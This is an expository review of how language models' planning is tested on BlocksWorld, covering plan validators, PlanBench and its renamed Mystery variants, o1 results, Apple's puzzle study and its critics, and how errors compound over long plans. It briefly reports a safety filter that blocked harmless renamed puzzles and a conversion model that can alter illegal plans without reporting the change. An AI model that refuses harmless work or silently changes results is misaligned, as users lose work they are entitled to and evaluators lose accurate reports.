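The argument that the Sussman anomaly needs six actions can be put in this form. In any legal state, each block still in its starting position has two outstanding actions, a block in the hand has one, and any other block has none. The initial state therefore has six outstanding actions, and every goal state has none. The collection contains every legal state paired with every cost that is at least 6 minus the state's number of outstanding actions. Each action costs 1 and reduces that number by at most 1, so no action leads from a pair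 in the collection to one outside it. Goal states appear in the collection only at a cost of 6 or more, so the six-action plan is optimal. For harder problems the certificate may be very long, and longer certificates take more time to check.

### Turning text into actions

A validator needs a list of formally written actions, so a language model's text must be converted into that form before the plan can be checked. This conversion can affect the score.

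Testers usually try to prevent parsing problems by prescribing the answer format. The prompt in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) includes the PDDL files, example plans from other domains, and instructions to put the plan between special tags and use only actions from the domain. A problem counts as solved if the output contains a plan that VAL accepts. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues describe their problems in ordinary English but keep the exact names of objects and actions, so that a program can still read the answers.

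Even with a fixed format, testers have to decide how strictly to enforce it. A model might write "move A onto B", which is a single action in the version of BlocksWorld without a hand but two in the four-action version. A strict parser rejects this, while a lenient one expands it into picking up A and stacking it on B, and may give the model credit for a step it never worked out. Another language model used for the conversion may correct an illegal plan without reporting the change.

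In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) use a strict check, in which one unreadable line fails the whole plan, and count refusals separately. As they gradually renamed the domain's terms without changing its structure, the share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40%. The model never refused, but it produced more unreadable actions and more illegal ones. Some of the drop may therefore come from trouble writing the new terms correctly rather than from choosing the wrong block.

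The validator also needs the right rules. Debnath and colleagues introduce their notation with an example in which blocks *a*, *b* and *c* are on the table, the hand is empty and the goal is to have *a* on *b*. They say that stacking *a* on *b* solves it in one action. Under the standard four-action rules, VAL would reject this plan because the hand is not holding *a*. The shortest valid plan has two actions.

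### The reasoning behind a plan

VAL accepts a valid plan whether the model worked it out, recalled it from its training data or made a lucky guess.

Written reasoning gives the tester more to check if it describes the states clearly. "Now the red one is free" could mean that the red block is clear or that it is in the hand. Omissions are ambiguous too. If a model doesn't mention block C after a step, it may have left it out by mistake or may be listing only what changed. Asking for every fact in a fixed format solves this but changes the task, since keeping a complete record may help the model plan.

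A program can verify that each written state follows from the last, but not that the model used those states to choose its actions. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues caution that a model's explanation need not reflect the computation that produced its answer, and they base all their measures on actions.

Some commercial reasoning models hide their reasoning or show only a summary, so the tester can't check the states in the hidden text. A summary may leave out a mistake that the model later corrected, or hide a gap in the reasoning. The tester can ask for a list of states alongside the final plan, but the model may write that list after it has settled on the plan, so an accurate list is weak evidence that the hidden steps were correct.

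### Can a model replace the validator?

The checking algorithm is simple enough that a language model might be able to carry it out. If so, the model could find and correct its own mistakes and judge plans in domains that have no written formal rules. The evidence on whether models can do this has changed considerably since 2024.

Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4, which was one of the strongest models at the time. In each round, GPT-4 proposed a plan. A separate prompt then asked it to judge whether the plan was valid and explain any fault. If it rejected the plan, its criticism went into the next prompt along with all the earlier attempts. The loop ended when GPT-4 accepted a plan or reached the limit of 15 rounds. For comparison, they ran the same loop with VAL as the judge.

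On 100 BlocksWorld instances, GPT-4 solved 40% at the first attempt, 55% when it judged its own plans, and 87% when VAL judged them and reported the first error. Ordinary BlocksWorld was an exception to the paper's general conclusion that self-criticism makes performance worse. Self-criticism did lower performance in the other tests, which included an arithmetic puzzle, graph colouring and a renamed version of BlocksWorld.

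Much of VAL's benefit came from allowing more guesses. GPT-4 solved 68% of problems when the researchers gave it no feedback and asked the same question up to 15 times, stopping when VAL accepted an answer. It solved 60% when told only that its previous plan was wrong, and 87% when told which action had failed. The paper plays down the value of detailed feedback, but the difference between 60% and 87% suggests that it helped in BlocksWorld.

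In a separate experiment, GPT-4 judged 500 BlocksWorld plans of various kinds. It recognised 78 of 100 correct plans and rejected 70 of 100 plans that contained an illegal action. Its explanations correctly identified the first illegal action and the missing preconditions for only 8 of those 100 illegal plans. The paper's overall figures are inconsistent. It reports an accuracy of 71.8%, but its counts of wrong verdicts imply 82.4%, and its breakdown by type of plan implies 85.4%.

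In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 correctly rejected a plan but for the wrong reason. It rejected the plan at step 7, claiming that a yellow block had a blue block on top of it. The blue block was actually on a red one, and step 7 was legal. The plan failed at step 9, which involved picking up the red block from underneath the blue one. Two attempts later, GPT-4 accepted a plan in which every action was legal but only one of the three goals held at the end.

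In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) obtained much better results with a similar loop. They mainly used an October 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the checking prompt, they gave the model the PDDL rules and told it to follow the same steps as the validator, going through the plan one action at a time, looking up the preconditions, deciding whether they hold, and writing out the resulting state. The model could revise its plan up to ten times, and VAL scored the last version.

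| Model and instances | First answer | Model judges its own plans | VAL judges the plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 100 instances (Stechly and colleagues) | 40% | 55% | 87% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 600 instances with 3 to 5 blocks (Bohnet and colleagues) | 49.8% | 89.3% | 91.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 1,000 instances with 3 to 7 blocks (Bohnet and colleagues) | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |

The two studies used different models as well as different checking prompts, and Gemini was given 16 solved examples before planning. But Bohnet and colleagues also compared prompts on the same model, using 1,000 further instances with 3 to 7 blocks. The full instructions raised the score from about 56% without checking to 79.5%. The score was 74.4% without the PDDL rules, and 64% without either the rules or the three numbered steps. It was 57.5% when the prompt asked only for a chain-of-thought check, in which the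 model reasons in writing without a prescribed method. Most of the benefit therefore came from making the model track the state explicitly.

The remaining errors were mostly invalid plans that the model accepted, and they lowered the score more on larger problems. The 89.3% for the smaller instances comes from a majority vote among five separate checks. With a single check, the score was 85.5%, 6 points below the result with VAL. Also with a single check, the gap was 13 points for instances with up to seven blocks.

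Newer models are better at judging whether a plan is valid. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on plans from PlanBench, a collection of planning tests. GPT-4o classified 80.37% of the plans correctly as valid or invalid, and GPT-5 classified 99.59% correctly. The paper mainly proposed a different method, in which the model translates each plan into a formal description for a separate program to check. With GPT-5, this method was less accurate than asking the model directly. It was right 95.89% of the time, even after excluding the 6.87% of cases in which the program couldn't reach a verdict.

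A judge as good as GPT-5 is useful for catching mistakes, but it isn't a good replacement for VAL in a BlocksWorld test. An error rate of 0.4% is too high to separate two models that solve 99.5% and 99.8% of the instances. On longer plans, the judge has to track the blocks through many more actions, which is part of the ability being tested. If the same model both plans and judges, a misunderstanding of the rules can cause an error in the plan and also make the model miss it when judging. VAL avoids these problems and takes almost no compute, whereas Gemini's loop took about six model calls per problem, or fourteen with voting.

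Model judges matter more where no formal rules exist. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5-mini to decide whether plans written in ordinary language matched a reference answer, but they describe such judges as brittle and call for better methods. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) compares Gemini 3 Pro's judgements with human ones on 720 samples. They agreed in 92.22% of cases when the model could see a reference answer, and in 80.83% when it couldn't.

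## PlanBench: small problems and renamed actions

Many claims about language models and BlocksWorld come from PlanBench, a suite of tests for language models. BlocksWorld is one of the domains in the suite, though people sometimes use the two names interchangeably. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) started with two domains, BlocksWorld and Logistics. In Logistics, trucks carry packages within cities and aeroplanes carry them between cities.

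### From random instance to score

A generator creates random instances in PDDL. A translator turns each one into English, using a fixed template for every fact and action, so the model reads sentences like "the red block is on top of the blue block". The classical planner Fast Downward supplies the solved examples for the prompt and the cost of an optimal plan. The translator turns the model's answer back into PDDL, and VAL checks the plan. The model has to write one action per line, and its answer counts as wrong if the translator can't extract a plan from it.

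To add a domain, a tester writes its rules, a generator and a set of templates, but can reuse the planner and the validator. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026), for example, tests models on the two original domains and on Gripper, in which a robot carries balls between rooms.

The main BlocksWorld set has 600 instances with three to five blocks, and their shortest plans take between 2 and 16 actions. If the goal lists which block is on which, and the blocks' names are ignored, there are only 2,368 possible pairs of starting arrangement and goal at this size, including trivial ones.

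PlanBench has eight kinds of task, one of which comes in three versions. Valmeekam and colleagues tried them on GPT-4 and on InstructGPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, with these results for BlocksWorld:

| Task | What the model has to do | GPT-4 | InstructGPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan generation | Find a valid plan | 34.3% | 6.8% |
| Cost-optimal planning | Find a cheapest plan | 33% | 5.8% |
| Plan verification | Judge a plan and, if it fails, explain why | 58.6% | 12% |
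| Plan execution | Give the state that results from a series of actions | 31.8% | 0.6% |
| Replanning | Find a new plan after an unexpected change | 48.1% | 6.6% |
| Plan generalisation | Extend a pattern from an example plan | 28.2% | 9.8% |
| Plan reuse | Solve a problem that needs only the first part of an example plan | 65.3% | 17% |
| Goal reformulation: new order | Solve the example problem again with its goals reordered | 76.8% | 77.8% |
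| Goal reformulation: full to partial | The same, with fewer goals | 87% | 77.8% |
| Goal reformulation: partial to full | The same, with more goals | 58% | 60.5% |

The older model kept up with GPT-4 only on goal reformulation. When the goals are reordered or reduced, the prompt already contains a correct plan and the model can copy it.

The plan-execution task involves no search, because the model receives a legal series of actions and only has to apply their effects. GPT-4 got 191 of 600 instances right, slightly fewer than the 206 for which it found a valid plan. This suggests that GPT-4 probably didn't usually find its plans by working out each state in turn, although having to give the complete final state is a demanding test of whether a model has followed a plan.

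GPT-4 wasn't reliably better on instances with shorter solutions. It would have been if its errors came from a small, constant risk at each step. Its valid plans could also be longer than necessary. In the four-block example where red starts on blue, yellow starts on orange, and the goal is to have orange on red, it unnecessarily put the red block on the table and used six actions instead of four. It gave the same six actions when the prompt asked for the quickest plan.

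### People, prompts and fine-tuning

In their 2023 companion study, Valmeekam and colleagues gave 50 people one instance each from the same 600. Thirty-nine (78%) produced a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were optimal, although nobody was asked for the shortest one. With so few participants, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 87%. Even the low end is far above GPT-4's rate, but a model doesn't need a perfect score to match an ordinary person who has just read the rules.

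A second experiment tested whether GPT-4's suggestions helped people plan. The 48 participants who saw its plans were no faster or more accurate than the 49 who worked alone, and they found the task no less tiring. Three accepted an incorrect suggestion.

Changing the prompt hardly helped GPT-4. It solved 206 instances with one worked example and 210 with none. It solved 214 when the example also gave the state before and after every action and explained why the action was legal, and the prompt asked GPT-4 to do the same. It solved fewer when the prompts were in PDDL, 75 with an example and 106 without.

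The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3, an older model, on 1,000 BlocksWorld instances that were not in the test set. It then solved 122 of the 600 test instances, which they describe as a limited improvement, although it had solved only 6 before. Because there are so few possible combinations of start and goal, many test instances probably differed from training instances only in the colours of the blocks, so a good deal of the gain may have come from memorization.

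### Mystery BlocksWorld

PlanBench also includes versions of its domains with the names changed. Mystery BlocksWorld uses ordinary but misleading words:

| BlocksWorld | Mystery BlocksWorld |
|---|---|
| Pick up, put down | Attack, succumb |
| Stack, unstack | Overcome, feast |
| The block is clear | Province |
| The block is on the table | Planet |
| The hand is empty | Harmony |
| The hand holds the block | Pain |
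| One block is on another | One object craves another |

Suppose block B is on block C and the goal is to have C on B. In the renamed version, object B craves object C, and the goal is for C to crave B. The solution is to feast B from C, succumb B, attack C, and overcome C from B. The prompt lists the preconditions and effects of all four actions, so it contains enough information to solve the problem. A second version replaces the words with random strings of letters and digits.

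Renaming does not affect a classical planner because the problem's structure stays the same. Let φ give each fact and action a distinct new name. The preconditions and effects of φ(*a*) are then the renamed preconditions and effects of *a*. An action *a* is permitted in state *s* exactly when φ(*a*) is permitted in φ(*s*), and if *a* leads from *s* to *s′*, then φ(*a*) leads from φ(*s*) to φ(*s′*). Every valid plan in one version therefore corresponds, step by step, to a valid plan of the same length in the other.

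GPT-4's scores collapsed. These are the numbers of instances it solved out of 600 with natural-language prompts:

| Version | No example | One example | Example with states written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names | 210 | 206 | 214 |
| Misleading words | 1 | 26 | 54 |
| Random strings | 0 | 12 | Not tested |

### The argument from renaming

Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that any success the models had was probably due to "pattern matching rather than reasoning". A system that works from the stated preconditions and effects should do equally well under any names, because the names play no part in the solution. GPT-4 did far worse under new names, so it must have relied on something besides the stated rules, most likely what it had learned from text about blocks, stacking and picking things up.

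The argument's weak point is its assumption that names can't affect a reasoner's performance. They don't affect a classical planner, which never misremembers a fact, but they may affect a system that follows the rules imperfectly. A person who has to remember that "province" means clear and "pain" means held will lose track more often, even while reasoning in the same way. The 50 people in the human study worked with ordinary blocks, so we don't know how much renaming would have lowered their scores.

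Small error rates also compound over a plan, as in the earlier example of a 1% error rate. A model with an 88% chance of getting each action right completes an eight-action plan about 36% of the time, close to GPT-4's ordinary score. With a 67% chance, it completes the plan about 4% of the time, close to GPT-4's score on Mystery BlocksWorld with one example. On this account, renaming the actions made GPT-4's records much less reliable without changing its method.

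Some of the evidence on GPT-4 fits this explanation. Writing out the states barely changed its score on the ordinary problems but more than doubled its score on the problems with misleading words, from 26 to 54 out of 600. One would expect this if the misleading words made it harder to keep track of the states, though 54 is still a very poor score.

Most of the other evidence goes against it. In a later study, the researchers included a key in the prompt explaining that "province" means clear, "attack" means pick up, and so on. They also suggested that the model translate the problem into blocks, solve it and translate the answer back. GPT-4 still solved only 10%. In the 2023 study, they took 50 instances of each version that GPT-4 had failed and told it what VAL had found wrong, for up to 15 rounds. It eventually solved 41 of the ordinary instances but only 5 of the renamed ones. If GPT-4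 had only been losing track of occasional facts, being told which preconditions it had broken should have helped it more with the renamed instances.

GPT-4's plans for the renamed problems were not close to correct either. The researchers passed GPT-4's plans to LPG, a planner that repairs a flawed plan step by step. For ordinary BlocksWorld, LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps when it started from GPT-4's plan, compared with 15.8 when it started from nothing. For Mystery BlocksWorld, starting from GPT-4's plan did not shorten the search, and LPG needed 16.1 steps.

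GPT-4 also made mistakes on ordinary BlocksWorld that poor record-keeping doesn't easily explain. The researchers rechecked its plans under very lenient rules, which ignored all preconditions and never let an action make a fact false. Under these rules, a plan fails only if some goal was not true at the start and no action in the plan makes it true. For example, a plan fails if the goal is to have orange on red, orange doesn't start there, and the plan never stacks it there. About 39% of the plans still failed.

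There is good evidence, then, that GPT-4 depended heavily on familiar words, but it is harder to show that it wasn't reasoning at all. Renaming can also lower a score for reasons unrelated to planning. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro produced no answers to the Mystery prompts because its safety filter rated them as possibly dangerous, presumably due to words such as "attack" and "pain".

### The o1 study

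In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, which it had trained to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Within about a week, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati had tested them on PlanBench in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024). They called this new kind of system a large reasoning model, or LRM. A follow-up paper the next month, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), added o1-mini's score on random strings.

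| Test | Instances | o1-preview | o1-mini | Best earlier model, standard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | 600 | 97.8% | 56.6% | 62.6% (Llama 3.1 405B) |
| Misleading words | 600 | 52.8% | 19.1% | 4.3% (GPT-4) |
| Random strings | 600 | 37.3% | 3.5% | 2% (GPT-4) |
| Longer problems | 110 | 23.6% | Not tested | Not tested |

Models had made slow progress on the original set for two years before o1-preview solved nearly all of it. It was also the first model to do well on the renamed versions. The researchers had created new random strings in case the well-known "attack" and "feast" vocabulary was in o1's training data. They also changed the prompt format, so the drop from 52.8% to 37.3% may not be due to the names alone. Logistics showed a similar pattern in the follow-up, where o1-preview solved 94% of 200 ordinary instances and 52% with random names.

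o1-preview didn't always keep to the required format, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini convert its answers to PDDL before checking them, which may have altered some plans.

The longer problems had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 actions. o1-preview solved 26 of the 110, mostly ones that needed fewer than 28 actions. The amount of reasoning it wrote levelled off on harder problems, and the researchers suspected that OpenAI had capped it, which would partly explain the score.

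The researchers also made 100 instances impossible by adding a contradictory goal, such as having C on D as well as D on C. o1-preview correctly identified 27 of them as unsolvable. For 19 it returned an empty plan without explanation, and for the other 54 it gave a full plan that couldn't work. In one case it counted a goal as met because it had been true at some point during the plan. In another, it counted A as being on C because A was on B and B was on C. With random strings in place of ordinary names, it identified only 16% of the impossible instances and wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible, which it never did with ordinary names.

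Running o1-preview cost $42.12 per 100 instances, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4 and $0.44 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The o1 experiments had cost $1,897.55 by the time the paper appeared. o1-preview took an average of 40 seconds on an ordinary instance, 83 on one with misleading words and 111 on one with random strings. Fast Downward solved every instance of all three versions on a personal computer, in about a quarter of a second each.

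Valmeekam and colleagues took the results as evidence that earlier models had mostly retrieved their answers and that o1 did something closer to reasoning. Their results also complicate the argument that a drop in accuracy after renaming shows pattern matching. o1-preview's accuracy fell from 97.8% to 52.8%, which by that argument would mean that it solved nearly half of the ordinary instances by pattern matching. It is at least as plausible that it used one method throughout and that unfamiliar names made the method slower and less reliable, which would also explain why it took twice as long on the renamed instances.

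### Which names do the damage

If renaming hurts a model only by removing helpful associations, the choice of new words shouldn't matter much. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, tested this with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model whose internal workings are open to inspection. They gave it 300 four-block problems in many different vocabularies. It solved 96% of them with ordinary names. With other names, its score ranged from 5% to 65%:

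| New words for pick up, put down, stack and unstack | Solved |
|---|---|
| plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 5% |
| open, close, connect, disconnect | 5% |
| release, grasp, separate, combine | 7% |
| prosecute, acquit, testify, appeal | 14% |
| flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | 29% |
| attack, succumb, overcome, feast | 33% |
| illuminate, silence, distill, divest | 47% |
| whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | 48% |
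| Random strings | 65% |

The problems were the same each time, so a single "renamed" score depends heavily on an arbitrary choice of words. Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that words from one coherent subject, such as gardening or law, are hardest because the model can't ignore their usual meanings. In the third row, "release" means pick up and "grasp" means put down, nearly the reverse of normal English. This interference is a different problem from being unable to plan without familiar words.

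That can't be the whole explanation, though. Invented words like "flixate" have no usual meaning to interfere, yet QwQ-32B did worse with them than with "illuminate" and "silence". A set of cooking terms, about as coherent as the gardening set, gave 27%.

The 65% for random strings has a simpler cause. In its written reasoning, QwQ-32B identified the problem as BlocksWorld and translated the strings back into blocks. It needed about 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000. The researchers infer that its training data included some version of Mystery BlocksWorld. They had made up these strings themselves, so the model can't have memorised their meanings. But it may well have learned that a puzzle with four meaningless actions is usually BlocksWorld, in which case the obfuscation prompted the recall it was supposed to rule out.

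Another way to test the argument is to separate understanding the renamed rules from carrying them out. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, Ishay and Lee (2026) had models answer 100 Mystery BlocksWorld problems both by writing the plan themselves and by describing the problem in Answer Set Programming (ASP), a language for stating the conditions that a solution must meet. With ASP, a separate program searched for a solution, and the model could revise its description if the result looked wrong.

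| Model | Writes the plan itself | Describes the problem for a solver |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.7% | 98.3% |
| o4-mini | 81.0% | 72.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 79.7% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.3% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 10.3% | 13.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash failed a third of the problems on its own but described nearly all of them correctly for the solver. It had evidently understood what the strange words meant within the problem, and failed at finding the plan or keeping track of the state. This strongly supports the rival explanation for that model, but the result doesn't carry over to all the models. DeepSeek V3, the only one that isn't a reasoning model, did badly with and without the solver. o4-mini did worse with the solver than without it, perhaps because it was weaker at writing ASP.

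In the gradual renaming experiment by Debnath and colleagues, the model's success rate fell by less than half even when every term was new. This result also fits a loss of reliability better than a loss of all ability.

The argument from renaming is therefore strongest against the models that first prompted it. GPT-4 could solve almost none of the renamed problems, even with a key or a validator. Later reasoning models can often solve them, and how much their scores drop depends on which words the tester picks and whether the models recognise the puzzle. For these models, a lower score under renaming is evidence that names affect performance, but it doesn't identify the reason.

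### The original set today

The 600 original instances can't reliably distinguish models that solve nearly all of them. o1-preview missed 13 in 2024, and scores of 98% and 99% would differ by only six instances, which could easily be chance. The answers have also been public for years, so even a model with a perfect score might have seen them in training.

The original problems still distinguish weaker models. Kharlapenko and colleagues tested models on 300 four-block problems with ordinary names. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 38%, Llama 3.3 70B 40%, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs 81%, and GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, 92%. Researchers also still use the set to measure how much a method improves a particular model, as Bohnet and colleagues did when they had Gemini 1.5 Pro criticise its own plans.

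Stanford AIMS Lab's database entry *PlanBench*, which pools published results, lists the benchmark as not saturated. The label applies to a mixed pool of 11,076 items, including runs in which models received feedback, so it is weak evidence of how well strong models do on the 600 original instances.

Mystery BlocksWorld has stayed useful as a test for longer. In Ishay and Lee's test, scores ranged from 10.3% to 83.7%, a spread wide enough to tell models apart. But the three best models, all from 2025, scored within about four points of each other on 100 problems each. Newer models may have closed most of the remaining gap to a perfect score.

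PlanBench's problem generator is likely to outlast its fixed set of instances. *Search, Fail, Recover* used PlanBench's framework to make its larger problems. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) instead took the problems for *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* from a recent planning competition, which let them compare GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 with a classical planner on tasks designed for planners.

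## Experiments with longer problems

The original PlanBench instances need at most 16 actions, so even a perfect score on them is weak evidence that a model can produce longer plans. o1-preview solved nearly all of them but fewer than a quarter of longer instances, which needed at least 20 actions. Several groups have studied this kind of drop by adding blocks while keeping the rules and the type of problem the same.

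### Worked examples and taller towers

Chain-of-thought prompts often include worked examples that explain every step, and some researchers had claimed that a model can learn a general procedure from them. If so, the model should be able to apply it to larger problems. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, tested this on GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. They gave the models table-to-stack examples with towers of two or three blocks, then test problems with towers of 3 to 20 blocks.

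Their main comparison used 261 problems in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single tower. Such problems require no search, and the solution takes 4 actions for 3 blocks and 38 for 20. The prompts ranged from a general encouragement to a method that works only for this type of problem:

| What the prompt added | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
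| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| An example giving the state before and after each action, and why the action is legal | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| A method for any BlocksWorld problem: put every block on the table, then build the goal | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Solved examples of this type of problem, without explanation | 8.8% | 18.0% | 15.7% |
| A method for this type of problem only | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

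Solved examples without an explanation hardly helped GPT-4, so the explained method must have made most of the difference. GPT-4 did almost as well with the method for any BlocksWorld problem as with the narrowest prompt, and Claude 3 Opus did better with the general method. These figures, from Stechly and colleagues, contradict their claim that only the narrowest prompt came close to the best result.

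The evidence on tower height is stronger. Accuracy dropped sharply as the towers grew taller than those in the examples. The models did best on an even narrower set of problems, in which the goal was always to stack the blocks in alphabetical order, so the next block was the next letter. Sampling several answers and taking the most common one lowered the scores.

The researchers concluded that the models had matched the pattern of the examples without learning the procedure. The same procedure builds a tower of 3 blocks or 20, so a system that has learned it can apply it to both. But the taller tower takes more steps, each a chance for a mistake, so accuracy could fall even if the system has learned the procedure.

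### Apple's puzzle experiments

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a similar experiment on reasoning models. Its four puzzles are BlocksWorld, the Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing (pairs of people cross a river in a small boat, with restrictions on who may be together) and Checker Jumping (two sets of pieces change places along a line). The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. They also tested o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. For each size of puzzle, they collected 25 answers from each model, with a limit of 64,000 tokens for Claude and DeepSeek.

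Their BlocksWorld puzzle is the three-position version, in which the solver has to interleave two starting stacks in the first position. For any even number of blocks *n*, the following method solves it in 2*n* − 1 moves:

1. Move every block except the bottom one from the first stack onto the second.
2. Move the remaining block to the empty third position, then put the others back on top of it. The first stack is now in the third position, in its original order.
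3. Build the goal in the first position by taking the top block from the second and third positions in turn.

A problem with 30 blocks therefore needs at most 59 moves. The number of blocks determines both the start and the goal, so there is only one problem of each size. The 25 answers measure how reliably a model solves that one problem, which may be easier or harder than other problems with the same number of blocks.

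A simulator checked each answer as a validator would and recorded the first illegal move. The researchers also used it to check the solutions Claude considered while reasoning. A program extracted each complete list of moves from the reasoning, removed duplicates, and noted where each list appeared, and the simulator then checked the lists. Across the four puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution to an easy problem early, then went on to consider wrong ones. On moderately hard problems, correct solutions tended to appear late, after several wrong ones. On the hardest problems, Claude's reasoning contained no correct solutions.

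The final answers followed a similar pattern. On small problems, the models without extended reasoning did at least as well as the reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized problems, and both kinds fell to almost zero on larger ones. In BlocksWorld, this happened at 30 blocks according to the revised version of the paper, and above 40 according to the first. Apple published graphs of the success rates without the exact values for each size, as *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) points out.

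Language models normally choose each token partly at random, and critics had suggested that this would eventually cause a mistake in a long answer. The Apple researchers therefore also ran DeepSeek-R1 with the randomness turned off. They report that it failed at roughly the same problem sizes as before, but this isn't true of BlocksWorld. With randomness, R1 solved the four-block problem 44.1% of the time, one of the few exact figures for BlocksWorld, and didn't reach near-zero accuracy until 30 blocks, whereas without randomness it already failed at four. A model without randomness gives essentially the same answer every time, and there was only one problem per size, so this "collapse" at four blocks could be a single wrong answer repeated.

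As the problems grew, the models at first wrote longer reasoning, but near the point where their accuracy collapsed they began to write less, even though most were far from the token limit. The effect was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude. The Apple researchers took it as a sign of a fundamental limit on how well reasoning models can scale to harder problems. But the experiment didn't force the models to reason for longer, so it doesn't show that they would still have failed with more reasoning.

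### Which objections apply to BlocksWorld

Lawsen (2025) soon replied to the paper in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, and credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The best-known objections concern puzzles other than BlocksWorld.

The clearest error was in River Crossing. Apple had included problems with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, which have no solution, and had counted every answer to them as a failure. The revised paper omits these problems. The researchers replied that the models had mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and that the three-pair problem can be solved in only 11 moves. BlocksWorld problems always have a solution, because three positions are enough to reach any goal.

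Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi answers, which roughly double in length with each extra disc, were too long to write out. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for only 12 or 13 discs. Lawsen acknowledged that most models failed before nine discs, but suggested that they cut their answers short before reaching the limit. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disc puzzle, they nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials.

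The Apple researchers answered that the models usually made their first mistake long before the end of the solution. With eight discs, the full solution takes 255 moves, and the models tended to go wrong at around the 40th. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and giving it the current position each time. It still began to fail at about eight discs. Output length is therefore at most part of the explanation for the Tower of Hanoi. It can't explain the BlocksWorld result, because at ten tokens per move a 59-move answer takes about 590 tokens, less than 1% of the limit.

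A third objection does apply to BlocksWorld. The simulator rejects an answer if a single move is wrong, so a model that is very reliable at each step can still fail most long problems. Lawsen calculates that a model with a 99.99% chance of getting each token right would produce a perfect 10,000-token answer only about 37% of the time. BlocksWorld answers are much shorter, so the effect is weaker for the same error rate.

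Lawsen's only objection specific to BlocksWorld concerns the instructions. The prompt asked for the "minimum sequence of moves", but the simulator accepted any valid plan. Finding a shortest plan is NP-hard in general, so a model that followed the instructions might have attempted a much harder task than the one Apple scored. The mismatch is a flaw, and the Apple researchers didn't address it when they answered their critics. But it probably explains little of the failure. Apple's puzzle has a simple repeating pattern, so it isn't one of the hard cases. A model that couldn't find the shortest plan could also have submitted a longer one and passed. And if the search for a shortest plan had overwhelmed the models, one would expect their output to get longer as the problems grew, but it got shorter.

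Some of Apple's conclusions also don't carry over to BlocksWorld. The researchers gave models a complete algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi and for Checker Jumping, and were surprised that this didn't help. They didn't try this in BlocksWorld, where Stechly and colleagues had raised GPT-4's score from 3.8% to over 50% by explaining a method to it.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues didn't retest BlocksWorld either, but their River Crossing results suggest that problems with longer solutions aren't necessarily harder. When they used only solvable problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved those with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which can require 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves work.

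### How errors compound

The earlier example of a 1% error rate is one case of a general formula. If a model gets each action right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake, it completes a plan of *L* actions with probability

*p*^*L*.

For building a single tower from blocks on the table, the formula gives these success rates:

| Chance of getting each action right | 3 blocks, 4 actions | 10 blocks, 18 actions | 20 blocks, 38 actions | 100 blocks, 198 actions |
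|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 98% | 96% | 82% |
| 99% | 96% | 83% | 68% | 14% |
| 95% | 81% | 40% | 14% | Under 0.01% |
| 90% | 66% | 15% | 2% | Under 0.01% |

With three blocks, models that are 99% and 99.9% reliable per action look almost the same. With 100 blocks, one usually fails and the other usually succeeds. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the length at which a model's success rate falls to a chosen level *s*:

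*L* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

If errors are independent, a model that gets each action right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a plan of about 69 actions. At 99.9%, it has the same chance with about 693 actions, so cutting the error rate to a tenth lets a model complete plans about ten times longer. Progress can therefore seem to have stalled on a short test while the length of plan that models can complete is growing fast.

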